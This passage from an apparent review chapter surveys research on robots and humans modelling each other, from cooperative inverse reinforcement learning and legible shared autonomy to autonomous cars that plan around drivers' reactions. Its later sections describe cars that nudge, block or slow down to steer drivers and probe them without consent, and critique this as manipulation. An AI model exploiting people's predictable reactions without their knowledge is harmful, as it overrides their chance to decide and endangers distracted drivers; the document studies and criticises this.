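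The language model, GPT-4o, sometimes misidentified objects in the pictures, and its comments on individual demonstrations didn't help. A newer model might do better.

People had this feedback throughout their teaching, so we can't tell from the study whether they would teach better without it. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) uses a design that could test this. Participants first choose ten demonstrations that they think will help the robot most, then teach with guidance from the robot, and finally teach without guidance again.

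Feedback can also correct a teacher's mistaken idea of what the learner knows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) tested a learner that estimates its teacher's false beliefs about it and reports what it has understood. People gave this learner more informative examples than they gave simpler learners, and rated its feedback the most useful. Many still said that all the learners were equally easy to teach.

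## Teachers and learners that model each other

A teacher who shows a task predicts what the learner will infer, and the learner may in turn know that she is teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the two as partners in a game. The paper starts from two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that learned a person's reward and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get coffee. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as she can is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

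### A reward that only one player knows

In a *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game, a person and a robot both act and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a prior over the possible rewards and learns from the person's actions. Neither player gets extra reward for teaching or learning. The person teaches and the robot learns because a better-informed robot will earn more of the reward they share.

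In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1, and the robot expects the person to make whatever is worth most to her. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51.

| She makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
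|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | **51.00** |

If she makes two staples, the robot learns that she prefers staples but not how slight the preference is, so it makes only staples. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 now and gains about 4 later. Making one of each is her best choice whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55. So even when a robot expects a person to perform the task as well as possible, doing so isn't always the best way to teach it.

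Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the task. The robot then steered itself from a random starting place, using rewards it had inferred with the taxi study's maximum entropy method. In an *expert* demonstration, the person earned as much reward as possible. In an *instructive* one, the person gave up some reward so that the features along the path were closer to what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true reward. In their illustrated example, the person giving the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the person giving the instructive demonstration visited both good areas.

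The experiment used 500 random rewards, with either three or ten features. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001): how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true reward, how far its predicted paths differed from the right ones, and how far the inferred reward was from the true one. No people took part, so the results show how much a teacher could help if she could calculate what the robot would infer.

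The teacher helped most when the robot modelled people's actions as moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from people's actions if it assumes they are random. If it assumes they are perfect, many different rewards lead to exactly the same path, so the teacher can't show the robot which reward is hers.

Solving these games takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to consider what the person would do under every possible reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person and a robot cooking together. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step each of them can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two recipes, the planner has to consider 64 combinations of the person's plan and the robot's action at each step, and with ten it would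 have to consider over four million.

Malik and colleagues reduce this to the robot's four actions. Since the person already knows the recipe, the planner can compute her best response to each plan the robot might follow and ignore her other responses. The method also allows her to be noisily rational instead of perfectly rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the person took less efficient actions that were clearer signals, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting them as signals.

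### When the robot is wrong about the teacher

Those gains depend on the robot being right that the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if it is wrong. They distinguish two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- A *literal person* just does the task, more or less efficiently.
- A *literal robot* assumes that the person is literal.
- A *pedagogic person* chooses demonstrations that will inform a literal robot.
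- A *pedagogic robot* assumes that the person is pedagogic.

In one example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is open, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is open. If the grass is closed, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot initially gives each possibility 50%, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, still gives the grass a one-in-three chance of being open. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, is certain that the grass is closed, because the person would have walked on it if it were open.

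To measure the effect of these beliefs in minutes, suppose that crossing open grass saves the robot 4 minutes on a later errand and asking for permission takes 1 minute. The robot crosses only if it is certain that crossing is allowed. A literal robot that has seen someone take the pavement will ask, because a one-in-three chance of saving 4 minutes is worth more than the 1 minute it takes to ask. The table shows how many minutes each pair saves on average.

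| Person | Robot | Grass open | Grass closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 3.5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The worst combination is a pedagogic robot with a literal person. If the grass is open but she happens to take the pavement, the robot mistakes her choice for a lesson to avoid the grass and doesn't ask. A literal robot with a pedagogic person makes a milder mistake, learning less than it could from her taking the pavement and spending a minute on an unnecessary question.

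Milli and Dragan prove that no game with a shared payoff can reverse this order. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. A pedagogic person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a literal person can't do better with a pedagogic robot.

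They conclude that a literal robot is the safer choice when the designer doesn't know how people will behave. In the example, it saves at least 1.25 minutes, while the pedagogic robot may save only 1. But the ranking doesn't show that the literal robot is better on average, because the two mismatched pairs differ in the person as well as the robot. If half of the people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot saves 1.5 minutes on average and the literal one saves 1.375. The literal robot saves more on average only if fewer than a third of people are pedagogic.

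### Real teachers and the model of them

Evidence from real demonstrations is less favourable to the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan took the recorded paths from the coloured-tile experiment of Ho and colleagues, treating the doing group as literal and the showing group as pedagogic. Each robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof suggests, the pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But even with people who *were* trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one. That difference wasn't significant, but the theory had predicted a clear advantage for the pedagogic robot.

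The pedagogic robot did have this advantage when simulated teachers followed the model exactly, so the problem must be how real teachers differ from the model. Some of them may not have been teaching much. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so people must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

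A better model of people might seem the obvious remedy, but giving the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models, which fitted people's behaviour far better, didn't make it more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting demonstrations and yet worse at inferring rewards from them. They prove it with an example of two rewards and nine demonstrations, three of them ambiguous. One model makes the demonstrations four times as likely as the other does, but gives the true rewards a lower combined probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper prints a formula for the second figure that would give 0.099 and reverse the result, apparently through a wrong exponent.)

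However, the example relies on a wrong prior. Both models treat the two rewards as equally common, although one reward produced twice as many demonstrations as the other. With the right prior, the model that predicts better also infers better. The example shows that a model that predicts better can still infer worse, but it does not show that this is what went wrong with the tiles.

None of this rules out pedagogic robots, because teachers and learners that model each other still do best when their models are right. One way to get those models right is to train both sides, as Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) did in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*. Their teacher and learner were both simulated robot arms, which moved three blocks into any of 35 arrangements. Suppose the goal is to put the blue block next to the green one, which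 is beside the red one. Moving the blue block over would leave it near both of the others, so a good teacher instead moves the green block away from the red one and next to the blue one.

The teacher learned to show its goal clearly by earning an extra reward whenever it could work out that goal from its own movements. The learner earned the same kind of reward while it practised. It also had to guess the goal of each demonstration, and the teacher told it whether the guess was right. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues report that this pair learned faster than an ordinary teacher and learner, and with less confusion about goals, especially when there were few demonstrations.

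This partly answers Milli and Dragan. The learner doesn't have to assume that its teacher is pedagogic, and it finds out when it has guessed wrong. But the teacher and learner were both programs with the same goals and the same possible actions, so the teacher could predict the learner by working out what it would do in the learner's place. A person teaching a robot can't rely on that similarity. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach, perhaps by keeping them simple.

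### Assistance that shows what the robot believes

People could also teach a robot more easily if they could see what it had inferred. This matters particularly in *shared autonomy*, where a person controls a robot with a joystick or similar device while the robot infers her goal and helps her reach it. Such systems can help people with motor impairments pick things up or feed themselves. But if a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, an arm that takes the shortest path doesn't show which one it has inferred the user wants, so she has to keep steering in case it is wrong.

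*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses legible motion to solve this. Its robot arm moves in ways that reveal what it has inferred about the user's goal, whereas the arms in earlier sections exaggerated their movements to reveal their own goals. Many times a second, it scores possible movements by how much more likely a user would be to move that way if she wanted the inferred goal than if she wanted the goal most easily confused with it. It then picks a movement that both scores well and makes progress, using a legibility weight to balance the two.

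The robot shows how confident it is by how much control it takes. The user starts with 60% of the control. Once the robot is more than 60% sure of her goal, her share falls towards 20% as the robot becomes surer and gets closer to the goal. Near the goal, for example, a robot that is 80% sure leaves her with 40%. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

Liu and colleagues first tested this with 20 people who steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. Each person did 15 trials, five at each legibility weight. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants said whether they thought the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They rated the robot from 1 to 10 after a further trial at each weight.

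| | No legibility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the target it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive its behaviour was | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they collaborated with it | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legibility, people named the target correctly only slightly more than half the time. The medium legibility weight brought nearly all of the improvement, and some people found the robot too assertive at the high weight. People also pushed the stick significantly less with either legible version.

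In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm with six joints to reach one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with legible assistance and five times without. With assistance, ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.08 to 8.25, and average pressure on the stick fell by 27% (p = 0.004). The movement took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, but people's total effort still fell by roughly 18% when the extra time was counted.

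The experiments don't show that people could tell how sure the robot was, because the rule for sharing control was the same in every condition and nobody was asked about the robot's confidence. The researchers also didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. They expect legible motion to help people notice mistakes sooner, but acknowledge that if the robot takes more control as it becomes surer, its mistakes could also be harder to resist. The study used only two targets, so it didn't test legible motion in the cluttered scenes where exaggerated motion becomes confusing.

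### How a robot's record affects people's corrections

When a person notices a robot making a mistake, she can take hold of its arm and move it where it should go. Robots that learn from such corrections usually treat them as evidence of what she wants, and may treat the lack of a correction as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct robots consistently enough to support these inferences.

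Sixty people each supervised a robot arm 64 times as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Half of them had a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of the trials if left alone, and the other half had one that would have succeeded in only 25%. Within each half, the robot's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, which made six groups of ten. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but its movements were planned in advance.

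People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and correct it later. With legible motion, people stepped in when 16% of the competent robot's path remained, compared with 4% for the incompetent robot. Predictable motion gave a similar result. People also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and give one that often fails the benefit of the doubt.

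The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and only 2.8% of the competent one's, which would fit this explanation. But these rates don't match the paper's counts. The incompetent robot was due to fail 1,440 times. If people had missed 11.3% of those failures, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, including the unnecessary ones, yet the paper counts 1,411. Swapping the two rates gives 1,409. The paper may therefore have mislabeled the rates, in which case people missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had expected.

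A robot can't safely treat silence as approval without considering its own record. Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to step in, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected with groups of ten. The comparisons of timing treat 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

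If people's expectations affect when they step in, the timing might also help a robot infer what they want. Suppose someone grabs the robot's arm just after it passes the turning for the blue hole, and her first push could be towards either blue or green. If people who want blue are three times as likely to step in at that moment as people who want green, the probability that she wants blue rises from 50% to 75%.

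Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this on recordings from the same shape-placing task. They describe 120 participants and 3,585 corrections, although the earlier paper reported 60 people. One program inferred the goal from where the person took hold of the arm and how she first moved it. Another used only the moment she stepped in, and a third combined the two.

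For corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, the combined program's estimate of the goal was significantly closer to the truth than either of the others. When the researchers also included corrections that began later, the combined program did worse than the one that ignored timing. By then the arm was usually near the right hole, so the place where people took hold of it was already enough to infer the goal. Timing also didn't help once people had let go, because they usually did so very close to the goal. Many corrections came late, so timing would help with only some of them, but it could let a robot start moving to the right place before the person had finished pushing.

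To use timing, the program has to predict when people will correct the robot. A common assumption, again from the noisily rational model, is that corrections become exponentially more likely as the robot's path becomes less efficient. A program that also used other features, such as whether the robot was heading straight for the goal, predicted corrections better than one that used efficiency alone. Efficiency still mattered, especially for later corrections.

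All of this work used recordings, and the researchers have not yet built it into a robot that responds while someone is holding its arm. If people do step in sooner when they expect success, such a robot would also have to keep revising its predictions as it improved.

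## Cars that plan on how other drivers will react

In heavy traffic, a driver who needs to change lanes often can't wait for a gap, so she starts to move over and relies on someone to slow down. Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other cars would go and stayed out of their way, treating them as moving obstacles. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this approach makes autonomous cars defensive and hard for other drivers to read. According to Robohub, a car that keeps a fixed buffer zone around every vehicle may also be unable to change lanes at all in fast, dense traffic.

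One solution is to shrink the buffers when that is safe, and Robohub describes a system from MIT that recalculates them as the car drives. Sadigh and colleagues instead have the car predict how another driver would react to each of its possible actions.

### Predicting the response to each plan

Suppose an autonomous car is beside a human-driven one and needs to move into the driver's lane. The table shows how bad each outcome is for the autonomous car and the driver.

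| Car's plan | Driver's reaction | Cost to the car | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | Keeps her speed | 3 | 0 |
| Merge ahead | Brakes | 1 | 2 |
| Merge ahead | Keeps her speed | 101 | 100 |

If the car treats the other driver as a moving obstacle, it plans as if she will keep her speed whatever it does. It then calculates a penalty of 101 for merging ahead, so it slows down and merges behind her, or keeps waiting if there is no room there either. But she would much rather brake than collide. A car that takes this into account calculates a penalty of only 1 for merging ahead, so it merges ahead. Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast on a poster about their method.

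The method has five steps:

1. Record people driving in a simulator, and use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate their reward. It depends on things like speed, staying in lane and keeping away from other cars.
2. Take a possible plan for the car over the next few moments, and compute the driver's best response to it.
3. Score the plan by the car's own reward, assuming that the driver responds in this way.
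4. Adjust the plan to improve its score, and return to step 2 until no small change helps.
5. Carry out only the first part of the plan, then observe what the driver does and plan again.

This is a *nested optimisation*, because the car has to solve the driver's planning problem in order to solve its own:

driver's response to a plan = the actions that maximise her reward, given the plan

car's plan = the plan that maximises the car's reward, given her response to it

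Step 4 requires the car to know how a small change in its plan would change her response. Recomputing her best response for every such change would take too long. But at her best response, the slope of her reward is zero, since no small change in her actions would increase the reward. After the car changes its plan slightly, the slope must also be zero at her new best response, and from this the car can calculate how far her response will shift.

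For example, suppose the car moves *u* units into her lane and she brakes by *b* units. She chooses *b* to minimize the sum of two penalties, *b*² for braking and (*u* − *b*)² for being too close to the car. The derivative of this sum with respect to *b* is 4*b* − 2*u*, which is zero when *b* = *u*/2. She therefore brakes half a unit more for each additional unit the car moves over. The car's planner adds the effect of this extra braking to the direct effect of the car's own movement.

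### Letting the driver see the plan

The driver is also trying to predict the car, so her best action depends on what she expects it to do, which in turn depends on what it predicts she will do. Game theorists would look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side would want to change alone. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) gives three reasons for not doing this: it takes too much computation, people don't solve games in everyday tasks, and there may be several equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them.

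She simplifies the problem by having the driver respond to a fixed guess about the car's next moves, without trying to influence them. She then assumes that this guess is exactly right, as if the driver could see the car's plan in advance. She justifies this assumption by arguing that each plan covers such a short time that a person can extrapolate what the car is about to do. In effect, the car can then control the driver indirectly through its own actions.

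### Getting drivers to slow down, change lanes or go first

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method by adding a desired effect on the driver to the car's reward. When they penalised the car for the square of the driver's speed, it merged in front of her so that she would brake. When they rewarded it for her position to the left or right, it blocked two lanes so that she would move into the third. When they wanted her to cross an intersection first, the car backed up slightly.

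Nobody had programmed these tactics, and the planner had no model of communication. Judging by the learned reward, backing up works because a driver wants to make progress but also to stay away from other cars, so she has less reason to wait once the autonomous car has moved back. In *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016), Dragan told Nextgov that the same model wouldn't make the car back up on a highway. Nextgov notes that backing up could also be unnecessary if the driver was going to go first anyway, or dangerous if it might cause a collision.

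Ten people then drove against the car in a simple two-dimensional simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers compared the car with and without the added reward:

- People drove significantly slower when the car wanted them to slow down (p < 0.0001).
- They moved further left when the car wanted them on the left (p < 0.0001), and further right when it wanted them on the right (p < 0.001).
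- They crossed the intersection first significantly more often when the car wanted them to (p < 0.0001).

The effects were in the intended direction but didn't match the model exactly. For example, people's speeds differed from those of a simulated driver who followed the learned reward perfectly. The p-values also look too small, because the analysis seems to have treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent.

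The experiment shows that a car can influence people even with an imperfect model of them. It doesn't show that predicting people's responses works better than treating them as moving obstacles, because both versions of the car predicted responses. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combine and extend the 2016 work in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, and report that a car that predicts a driver's responses is more efficient than one that treats the driver as an obstacle.

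### Testing a driver with a nudge

The method so far assumes that all drivers have the same preferences, but some will brake to let a car in and others won't, perhaps because they haven't seen it. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car finds out which kind of driver it is dealing with by doing something that different drivers would react to differently.

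Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car nudges towards her lane, she has a 90% chance of braking if she is attentive and a 20% chance if she is distracted. The car should therefore expect her to brake 55% of the time. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or 11%.

The car measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when the two possibilities are equally likely. Entropy falls to 0.68 bits if she brakes and 0.50 if she doesn't. The average is 0.60, so the nudge should remove 0.40 bits of uncertainty on average. It would remove none if both kinds of driver reacted the same way. The table compares the nudge with the car's other options.

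| Action | Attentive driver brakes | Distracted driver brakes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |
| Drift slightly | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Nudge towards her lane | 90% | 20% | **0.40 bits** |
| Swerve sharply | 100% | 90% | 0.05 bits |

A sharp swerve gets the strongest reaction, but the car learns little from it because even distracted drivers usually notice. The most informative action is the one to which attentive and distracted drivers react most differently.

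Gathering information can't be the car's only aim, or it might take dangerous risks to learn about a driver. Sadigh and colleagues add its usual driving reward:

score = expected fall in entropy + *w* × usual driving reward

The weight *w*, which the researchers chose by experiment, sets the balance between driving well and learning about the driver. The car predicts reactions using the noisily rational model, with a separate reward for each kind of driver.

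### Drivers playing with their phones

The researchers tried this in three situations. On the highway, the car nudged towards the lane of a driver beside it, or braked in front of a driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward. They compared it with a passive car that updated its beliefs from what it saw but didn't try to provoke a reaction.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator, paying attention to the road in some trials and playing a game on a phone in others. On average, the cars estimated a 66% probability that a driver was attentive when she was attentive, and 34% when she was distracted. These figures combine the active and passive cars. In separate comparisons, the active car was significantly more accurate than the passive car with both attentive and distracted drivers (p < 0.0001).

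The active car also changed its behaviour as it learned. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less in front of her, or stopped at the intersection and even backed up to make room. The passive car detected much less difference between attentive and distracted drivers because it had given them little to react to.

The statistics have the same weakness as those in the first study, because the analysis probably counted many moments from the same drive. The participants were also young, and a collision in the simulator couldn't hurt them.

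Knowing more about the driver is useful only if it helps the car make a better decision. In the merging example, suppose an attentive driver will always brake for a real merge and a distracted one never will. If half of drivers are distracted, merging ahead has an average penalty of 51. If the driver brakes after a nudge, there is still an 18% chance that she is distracted, so the average penalty for merging ahead is about 19. The car should still merge behind her, which has a penalty of 3. If her reactions are independent, she would have to brake for three nudges in a row before merging ahead was better.

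Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal, and that it is hard to balance against the car's other aims. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that probing can also make the car more efficient.

### When the driver model is wrong

A prediction that is nearly always right can still lead to a bad decision. If the driver fails to brake with probability *p*, merging ahead costs 1 + 100*p* on average, which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above 2%. A car that plans only for the driver's most likely response ignores this risk. Sadigh suggests using a probabilistic model of drivers instead.

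The probabilities would have to come from a realistic model, though. With λ = 1, the noisily rational model makes braking e⁹⁸ times as likely as not braking, so a failure to brake is practically impossible under the model. Raising the probability of not braking to 2% would require a λ of about 25. But this would still represent the failure as a bad choice between braking and having a collision, when a driver looking at her phone doesn't know that she has to choose.

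The model of distracted drivers in the probing study has a similar problem. The researchers took the reward of an ordinary driver and reduced the weight on avoiding collisions, rather than learning the model from distracted people. The simulated driver is less likely to brake because she cares less about a collision, whereas a real distracted driver may care just as much and react too late. The two might respond similarly to a gentle nudge but very differently to a horn.

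Sadigh also reports that in the experiments, the car with the original driving reward sometimes got dangerously close to the human-driven car, collided with it, or drove off the road. She argues that cars on real roads will need formal safety guarantees and longer plans. One way to limit the damage from a wrong prediction is to require the car to keep an escape route open whatever the driver does. The car could still use its predictions to choose between safe plans, but it would have to give up some merges the driver would have allowed.

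The original model also covers only one human driver. If several people are reacting to the car and to each other, it is unclear whose response the car should predict first.

### Drivers who plan strategically

The merging example has two equilibria. In one, the car merges ahead and the driver brakes, with a penalty of 1 for the car and 2 for the driver. In the other, the driver keeps her speed and the car merges behind, with a penalty of 3 for the car and none for the driver. In the simplified model, the car commits to a plan first, so it chooses to merge ahead, where its own penalty is lower.

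A driver who understands this, and is confident that the car will avoid a collision, might keep her speed and wait for it to back off. Sadigh accepts that her model would not work well with adversarial drivers, but expects it to be good enough for everyday driving.

Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, use the same simplification and argue that it works in practice because the car keeps replanning. Replanning helps the car notice when a driver isn't giving way and move back in time. But each new plan still assumes that the driver will respond to the car's next move without trying to influence the car, so the car could repeat the same mistake.

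A strategic driver could also exploit this probing. The car retreats when it infers that she is distracted, so she can keep it out of her lane by ignoring its nudges. A better model would include drivers who pretend not to notice, but the car would then learn less from each nudge, because a driver who didn't react could be either distracted or pretending.

### Selfish and courteous cars

A car that predicts a driver's reaction perfectly may still treat the driver badly. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that selfishness wasn't a problem when cars just kept out of people's way. Once a car can predict that people will brake for it, a reward that counts only its own safety and progress may lead it to cut them off.

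They add a penalty for the inconvenience that the car causes:

car's cost = selfish cost + *k* × inconvenience to the driver

The inconvenience is the driver's cost minus what it would have been in some alternative situation, or zero if she is no worse off. In the merging example, she would have kept her speed at no cost, so merging ahead inconveniences her by 2. The car's total cost is then 1 + 2*k* for merging ahead and still 3 for merging behind, so it merges behind her if *k* is greater than 1.

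The penalty counts only how much worse off the car leaves the driver than she would be in the alternative, so the car isn't penalised for delays it didn't cause. It also gets no bonus for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues base this on the finding that people care more about losses than about equal gains.

They consider three alternatives: the car isn't there, the car does whatever is best for the driver, or the car carries on as it was. Suppose the driver wants to turn right into the path of an approaching autonomous car, and waiting for it to pass would leave her 2 units worse off than turning at once. Under the first two alternatives, she could have turned at once, so the car inconveniences her by 2 if it goes first. Under the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so the inconvenience is zero. In the simulation, the car let her go first under the first two alternatives and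 went first under the third. A designer therefore has to decide what a driver is entitled to expect, as well as how much weight to give her inconvenience.

In a simulated lane change, more courteous cars left the other driver a larger gap so that she could brake less, and merged behind her if she was going slightly faster. On a blocked road, a very courteous car backed up to stop a third car from getting in her way. This helped her at the expense of the third car, which the courteous car was not programmed to treat courteously. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to everyone at once is difficult.

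### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues also checked whether courtesy helps explain how people drive, using 153 lane changes recorded by cameras above Interstate 80 in California. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of the lane changes to learn two cost functions, one with the courtesy penalty and one without. They then used each function to plan the other 53.

The paths planned with courtesy were closer to the ones people had taken and left more room for the driver behind. The researchers tested the cost functions on lane changes they hadn't used for learning, so the improvement isn't just the result of having one more number to adjust.

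It is less clear that people leave room out of courtesy. A driver who makes someone behind her brake hard might get hit, so she has a selfish reason to leave a gap. The model's safety term depends only on the distance to nearby cars, so the courtesy term may be capturing a more sophisticated kind of caution. The learned weights are also hard to interpret separately. Adding the courtesy term reduced the weight on keeping to the speed limit about a hundredfold and increased the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration by a similar factor.

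Sun and colleagues warn that copying human preferences might not produce the cars we want, because people might prefer autonomous cars to be more courteous than they themselves are when driving, particularly when the cars are empty.

### Planning for both drivers

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, take a different approach, in which the car plans for both drivers together. It chooses a pair of plans to maximise

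α × car's reward + (1 − α) × driver's reward

then follows its own plan and uses the other one as a prediction of what she will do. The number α is the car's selfishness. At 1 it ignores her goals, and at 0 it ignores its own. In the merging example, the car would merge ahead of her only if α were greater than 0.5.

They tested this in a simulation where two cars start side by side and each needs to get into the other's lane within 100 or 200 metres. The program plans six seconds ahead in one-second steps. Each driver has five possible actions, so there are 25 combinations for each second and about 244 million for all six. The program must choose a plan within a fifth of a second, so it searches the most promising combinations first and ignores those that can't beat the best plan it has found.

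The researchers recorded 325 trials with 21 participants and tested six levels of selfishness for the autonomous car. Participants drove with a keyboard and didn't know that the other car was autonomous. They earned the most reward when α was 0.4 and changed lanes fastest when it was 0.6, which was significantly faster than when the car was completely selfish (p < 0.05). Bansal and colleagues report that a balanced setting also shortened the autonomous car's merging time.

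We can't tell from the experiment whether the benefit came from courtesy or from better predictions, because changing α changes both the car's objective and its prediction of what the driver will do. A completely selfish car chooses the driver's half of the joint plan without considering her goals, so it may predict her actions badly. The researchers also tested α = 0.6 for significance after seeing that it gave the fastest merges, which makes the p-value less convincing.

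### Influencing drivers for the good of traffic

Some ways of influencing drivers would benefit everyone on average. Lazar and colleagues want autonomous cars to form *platoons*, in which they follow each other closely and take up less road. The autonomous cars first have to get the human-driven cars between them to move. For example, an autonomous car might slow down in front of a driver so that she gets impatient and changes lanes.

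Suppose half the cars are autonomous, every car is 5 metres long, and cars normally stay 30 metres apart, but an autonomous car can follow another at 5 metres. If the cars are in random order, only a quarter of them can follow this closely, so each car needs an average of 28.75 metres of road. If all the autonomous cars in a lane form one long platoon, the average falls to 22.5 metres, and the road can carry 28% more cars than with random ordering.

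Lazar and colleagues prove that the best arrangement of cars can at most double a road's capacity compared with the worst assignment of cars to lanes. Much of the gain can come from putting autonomous and human-driven cars in separate lanes, leaving at most one mixed lane. Rearranging the cars within the mixed lane then adds at most 20% on a three-lane road, and at most about 8% with the distances above. Signs and lane rules might therefore achieve much of the benefit openly, without cars having to provoke individual drivers.

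The researchers themselves say that a car optimising its reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" a human driver's actions. A defender could reply that drivers influence each other all the time, by edging forward or slowing down to let someone in. A chapter on this research in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the purpose of the work as influencing people towards safer outcomes.

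But the same method works whether or not the outcome is good for the driver. Legible motion also changes what people do, but by giving them accurate information about the robot's goal. A car that slows down to make a driver impatient exploits her predictable reaction without telling her why. It might delay her so that people several kilometres away get home sooner. She might accept this if she knew about it and benefited from it on other days, but she hasn't had the chance to decide.

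### Probing without consent

Drivers haven't agreed to let a car test them. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether people would accept this probing, and that some might not react well. A defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car nudges towards her, in which case the test would change the behavior it was meant to measure.

The risk is also greatest for distracted drivers, who are least able to deal with it. In the example, 80% of them don't brake when the car nudges towards them, and the car learns that a driver is distracted when the driver lets it get close. It needs to leave enough space to retreat even if the driver never reacts. Human drivers test each other in the same way, but a company that sold thousands of such cars would decide how often everyone else on the road was tested.

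Some probes are much easier to justify. In one of Sadigh's simulations, a car was inferring whether a driver beside it was trying to merge into its lane. It slowed down and moved slightly away from her to make room. A driver who wanted to merge would start to move over, while one who didn't could carry on as before. The car found out what she intended and she merged sooner, although it was not rewarded for helping her.

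## How people behave around driverless cars on public roads

The drivers whom Sadigh and colleagues tested in a simulator knew that a mistake couldn't hurt them. On a real street, someone who misreads a car may be injured. If the car has no driver, a pedestrian can't make eye contact with anyone before she steps off the kerb, but she can still watch how the car moves. Before the law allowed empty cars on public roads, researchers hid the driver to study how people would manage with the car's movement alone.

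### A driver disguised as a seat

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as an empty car seat. He looked out through thin black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had fake sensors on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". At the exit of a car park on the Stanford campus, he timed his approach to reach the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. He also drove around a traffic circle full of cyclists.

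The researchers filmed 67 people and interviewed 30 of them. Of those interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

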